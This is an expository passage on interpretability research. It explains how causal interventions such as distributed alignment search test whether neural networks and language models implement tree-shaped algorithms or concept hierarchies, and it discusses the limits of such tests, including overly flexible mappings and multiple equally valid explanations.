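Nobody knows in advance which rotation separates the variables in a larger network. Geiger and colleagues introduced a method, distributed alignment search, that learns it. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions of the rotated state each variable gets. The program tries many base and source combinations, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the disagreement. *Addressing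 divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the rotated state as having one part for each variable and another for everything the algorithm leaves out.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a task with a natural tree-shaped solution. A small network received two pairs of items and had to output whether the relation between the items was the same in both pairs. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and "false" for A, B, C, C, where only one does. One way to solve the task is to compare the items within each pair and then compare the two results.

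In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, the search found states for both inner comparisons with 100% accuracy. A search over groups of individual units reached only 60%. The researchers could not split the state for the left-hand comparison to recover its first item, which suggests that this state recorded only whether the items matched. They concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". The result shows that a network can have internal states that play the role of a tree's inner nodes, although this tree is made of operations rather than concepts.

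Another of their experiments gives reason for caution when looking for a taxonomy. They trained BERT, an older language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences were identical except that one used a more general word, such as "car" instead of "taxi". The search found a state that seemed to record whether the first word implies the second, again with 100% accuracy.

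But the researchers could split this state into one part for each word with 97% to 98% accuracy. The state held the words "taxi" and "car" rather than the fact that taxis are cars. Copying both words into another sentence pair also copies their relation, so the intervention worked just as well as if the model had already computed that relation.

### The test for cat, dog, bird and plane

The same method can compare the two trees for cat, dog, bird and plane. The top fork of the semantic tree separates the three animals from the plane. The top fork of the visual tree, which is based on the network's distances, separates cat and dog from bird and plane. For each tree, the researcher searches for a state that represents the top fork, copies it from the network's run on a source picture into its run on a base picture, and checks the network's answer.

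| Base picture | Source picture | Answer if the semantic tree is right | Answer if the visual tree is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | cat | cat |
| Cat | Bird | cat | bird or plane |
| Cat | Plane | plane | bird or plane |
| Bird | Cat | bird | cat or dog |
| Bird | Plane | plane | bird |
| Plane | Cat | cat, dog or bird | cat or dog |
| Plane | Bird | cat, dog or bird | plane |

Some cells list several answers because the top fork only selects a branch. Once the network has taken the branch containing "bird" and "plane", a picture of a cat gives little guidance about which to choose.

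Copying the state from a plane to a cat is the most obvious experiment, but it can't settle which tree is right because both allow the answer "plane". Combinations that include a bird are more useful. For example, copying from a bird to a cat should leave the answer unchanged under the semantic tree but change it under the visual one. The trees make different predictions for six of the 12 ways to choose a base and a source from different classes. The wrong tree could still be right about the other six, so its accuracy means little unless it is compared with the other tree's.

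Copying from a dog to a cat checks the intervention itself. Under either tree, the answer should stay the same, so if it becomes "dog", the researcher has copied more than the top fork. Running the whole search for each of the fifteen possible trees would provide a shuffled control.

Both trees might do well. A network could have one state for "animal" and another for "sky in the background", which cross like the size and colour of the blocks. Each tree would then describe only part of the network.

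Finding a top fork also doesn't show that the network decides in order. In a decision tree, the fork between cat and dog matters only if the earlier forks lead to it. If the network works this way, copying that fork's value from a cat picture into the network as it processes a plane picture should change nothing, including the scores of classes the network doesn't choose. In a network that adds up evidence, like the deep linear network that turned a canary into a partly flying plant, the same change would raise the score for "cat" in any picture.

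### If dogs are daxable, are corgis?

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) compared how taxonomy and similarity affect property inheritance, which means extending a property from a category to its members. They told language models that dogs are "daxable", an invented property, and asked whether corgis are daxable too.

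Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people were more willing to extend a new fact about birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that penguins are birds. Psychologists had explained property inheritance by supposing that people store concepts in a hierarchy, in which case people should extend the fact equally to both. Sloman suggested that people may instead judge how similar robins or penguins are to birds in general.

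The study used 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members, and an equal number of unrelated pairs. Half of the unrelated pairs were as similar as possible and half were as dissimilar as possible. One measure of similarity came from text and another from people's choices of the odd one out in sets of three. By the second measure, a bee is more similar to the bird category (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). A model that follows the taxonomy should extend a property of birds to the penguin but not the bee, while a model that follows similarity should extend it more readily to the bee.

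Rodriguez and colleagues tested four small models that are now old. The table gives the results using people's judgements of similarity. The first column of figures shows taxonomic sensitivity, the share of pairs for which the model preferred "yes" for members and "no" for non-members. Guessing would score 0.5. The second shows the correlation between the model's preference for "yes" and similarity. The last two columns, which the next paragraphs explain, come from interventions.

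| Model | Taxonomic sensitivity | Correlation with similarity | Intervention accuracy, all kinds of pairs | Intervention accuracy, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With the text-based measure, taxonomic sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.90 and the correlation with similarity was 0.26 to 0.42. A model that used only the taxonomy would still show some correlation, because members usually resemble their category. But the models were more inclined to say "yes" to similar pairs than to dissimilar ones even within members and non-members separately. Both taxonomy and similarity therefore seem to affect the answers.

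Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a simple algorithm with a node for whether B is a kind of A. They then searched the models for a matching internal state, using a version of distributed alignment search from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many dimensions the state needs. Suppose the base prompt asks about birds and orchids, and the source prompt asks about birds and robins. Copying the right state from the source prompt's run into the base prompt's run should change the model's preference from "no" to "yes".

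The search worked best at the end of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. It worked poorly at the first noun, as expected, since the model hasn't yet read the second. As a control, the researchers trained the search to make the models answer with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". This always worked less well, so the search couldn't produce just any behaviour equally well.

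They then tested the state on hard pairs, where taxonomy and similarity conflict because a member doesn't resemble its category or a non-member does. If the state recorded only whether B is a kind of A, accuracy should have stayed the same. It fell from 0.80–0.85 to 0.63–0.67, even though the search had trained on both hard and easy pairs. With the text-based measure, it fell by only 0.03–0.05. Accuracy on the hard pairs also dropped substantially when the search trained only on easy pairs, for which both explanations predict the same answers.

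Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in these models. The results show that the best state the search found carries both. "Fundamentally" is harder to justify, because a search trained only on hard pairs might have found a state closer to pure taxonomy. The accuracy also doesn't rule out that the state, like BERT's, contains the two nouns and that later layers compare them.

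A hierarchy also has a direction, since all robins are birds but not all birds are robins. When the researchers swapped the nouns in pairs where one was a kind of the other, the models changed their preference from "yes" to "no" in only 24% to 49% of cases. People also generalise from robins to birds, so "yes" isn't absurd after the swap, but a "yes" in both directions may mean the model is responding to relatedness in general.

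The states differed more clearly between models. Rodriguez and colleagues took interventions that had correctly changed "no" to "yes" and tried them again with the nouns reversed. Intervening at the end of the second noun still produced "yes" in 71% to 77% of cases in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 7% to 8% in Gemma 2 9B. The larger model's state therefore depends on which concept is more general. Rewording the prompt made the smaller model's answers much more sensitive to the order of the nouns, so part of the difference between the models may come from the prompt's wording.

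### Reading a parent and changing it

Sakata and colleagues also use their maps from a concept to its parent to intervene on the model. To change the parent of Paris, they subtract the direction for "part of France" from the model's state at "Paris" and add the direction for "part of Germany". They do this in every layer, scaling the change to the size of the state. The intervention succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

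On Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues could read the correct parent in 75% of cases but change it in only 56%. The gap was much larger for some models and subjects. This table uses only examples that all four models answered correctly, so its figures differ slightly from those averages.

| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B, read | Llama 3.1 8B, changed | Qwen3 14B, read | Qwen3 14B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
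| Places | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

For organisms, a linear method could read the parent concept from Qwen3 14B's internal state 80% of the time, but intervening on the same directions changed the model's answer only 12% of the time. Relying on the first figure alone would overstate how much these directions control the model's answers.

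An intervention can fail even when the model uses the information, because the researchers may have changed the wrong direction, changed it too little, or changed it too late. On Llama 3.1 8B, limiting the intervention to layers 1 to 10 still changed 40% of the answers, while limiting it to layers 12 to 21 changed only 4%. The maps read the concept from layer 12, so information can remain readable where editing it has little effect, possibly because the model has already passed it to later words.

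The gap between reading and changing also depends on the format of the question. In the main experiments, the prompt listed possible parents and told the model to pick one. When Sakata and colleagues used plain sentences such as "Paris is part of", Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 79% for reading and 80% for changing. The gap also narrowed for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, to around 11 percentage points. The main results are therefore good evidence that success at reading and changing can differ, but not that parents are always much easier to read than to change.

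The shuffled control described earlier tested only reading. To check the interventions, Sakata and colleagues replaced each change with one of the same size in a random direction. These random changes succeeded in only 0.14% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect doesn't come from merely disturbing the model.

Random directions are a weak control, however, because almost any direction related to Germany should do better. Two simpler methods for finding directions provide a stronger comparison. Interventions changed 16% of answers when the directions came from averaging the states of all the concepts under a parent, 35% when they came from a standard linear classifier, and 56% when they came from the maps. Interventions using the maps also made 21% of answers about unrelated concepts wrong, compared with 19% for the classifier's directions.

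An intervention counts as a success if the new parent ranks above the old one, even if some other answer still ranks above both. In a separate count for Llama 3.1 8B, the intended parent ranked first in 31% of cases after the intervention, up from 1% before it.

The directions that changed answers were mostly specific to one subject. A map learned on one subject often worked for reading parents in another, but rarely for changing them. When the researchers used a single map for all subjects and levels on Llama 3.1 8B, success at reading parents fell from 75% to 66%, and success at changing them fell from 56% to 36%. These results give little support to the idea that the model uses one general state for "is a kind of" across subjects such as cities, dolphins and footballers.

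### Changing only the direct parent

If a model uses a concept's direct parent to work out the higher levels of a hierarchy, changing the parent should change those levels to match. For example, Tokyo's country is Japan, its region is Eastern Asia and its continent is Asia. If an intervention changes the country to France, the region should become Western Europe and the continent Europe. If it changes the country to China, the region and continent should stay the same.

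Sakata and colleagues tested this by changing the direct parent and then asking about each level separately. In one successful case, they changed the country of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia, although the researchers had edited only the country. The table shows how often each level behaved as expected for places on Llama 3.1 8B. "Changed" means that the new answer overtook the old one, and "kept" means that the old answer still ranked first.

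| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| In another region of the same continent | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| On another continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

The effect clearly reaches higher levels, but in the bottom row the model doesn't seem to work up the hierarchy one level at a time. The continent changed in 63% of cases and the country in only 30%, so in at least 33% of cases the continent changed without the country, which shouldn't happen if the model inferred the continent from the country.

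A likelier explanation is that the direction from Japan to France also points from Asia to Europe, because countries on the same continent have similar representations. The model could then use the city's altered state to get each answer separately. The two simpler methods showed the same pattern at lower rates. Averaging, for example, changed the country in 12% of cases, the region in 28% and the continent in 35%. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the effect passes from one level to the next, and they say that the mechanism remains unknown.

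The "kept" results are less impressive than the others, because an intervention that does nothing keeps every answer that was already right. Averaging kept 86% to 87% of these answers, slightly more than the maps did. Across all five subjects on Llama 3.1 8B, the maps failed to produce 65% of the expected changes, and in 86% of those failures the model's first choice didn't change.

### When any algorithm fits any network

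An intervention that has the effect a tree predicts is stronger evidence that the network uses the tree than a correlation between distances is, but it still depends on how the researcher maps the tree onto the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of almost any network that solves it.

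The proof's most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different states in each layer, and that for every possible answer, each layer has a state that leads to it. An unrestricted mapping can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the original inputs from the copied states, look up the algorithm's answer, and produce a state that makes the network give that answer. The mapping then computes the answer, and the network only outputs it. Even a tree that pairs cat with plane would pass the test if it gives the right labels.

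The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people and then say that one of them gave something "to" someone. The model has to supply the other person's name. Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a complicated mapping, they got 100% accuracy even on untrained language models, which can't do the task. Untrained networks reached more than 80% on the pair-comparison task that Geiger and colleagues had studied.

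The theorem does not apply if the mapping is restricted to rotations and other linear changes. For the largest language model tested, linear mappings scored close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, roughly in line with the model's own performance. But linear mappings can also be too flexible. Geiger and colleagues found rotations that let them manipulate the answers of untrained networks once the networks had many times more units than inputs. Sutter and colleagues add that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that the mappings had partly learned the task. They recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think a network stores the relevant information in linear form. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow.

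Testing on new material can help distinguish a mapping that has found how the model computes from one that works like a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues' mapping failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the mapping's training data. A lookup table has no entries for new names, whereas a mapping that had found how the model tracks the order of names should have worked with any names.

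Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply to Sutter and colleagues' proof in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network may implement every algorithm the proof allows, since the mapping lets someone control the network's answers. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases, and a mapping that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help with that.

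They give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also be able to do this with arrows pointing up and down. If the child can't, the child's inner state represents sameness only within a limited domain.

A concept hierarchy can be tested in the same way. A researcher who finds an "animal" state using cats, dogs and birds should check that copying it also works for horses. Sakata and colleagues came closest to this, because they used linear maps and tested them on branches of the hierarchy not used to fit them. Rodriguez and colleagues tested on new pairs, but with only 44 general categories, most must have appeared in training too. The taxonomic explanation did worst on their hard pairs, which were a tougher test.

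### When several explanations pass

Simple mappings don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check the possible explanations systematically. One network had two inner layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

There are several ways to build this function from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These two methods are small trees of operations with different inner nodes, but they always give the same answer.

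Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the network and found 159 ways to link them to its states with 100% interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. They found even more explanations when they started from the network instead of a candidate algorithm. They identified 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, and they could interpret each part as about 536 different arrangements of logical steps on average.

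As the inner layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity, and the researchers doubt that having one more part than its rival is reason enough to reject an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that a network and an algorithm can have more than one mapping between them.

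One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. If two trees predict how a model will respond to every intervention, either is good enough for someone who wants to control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, as long as researchers say that prediction and control are their goals. It is less satisfying for someone who thinks the network follows the steps "animal, then mammal, then cat", because the other tree describes different steps.

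Another reply is that these networks are too small to tell us much about language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models do far more than four things, so they might leave less room for rival explanations. But when the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do those layers' work. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.
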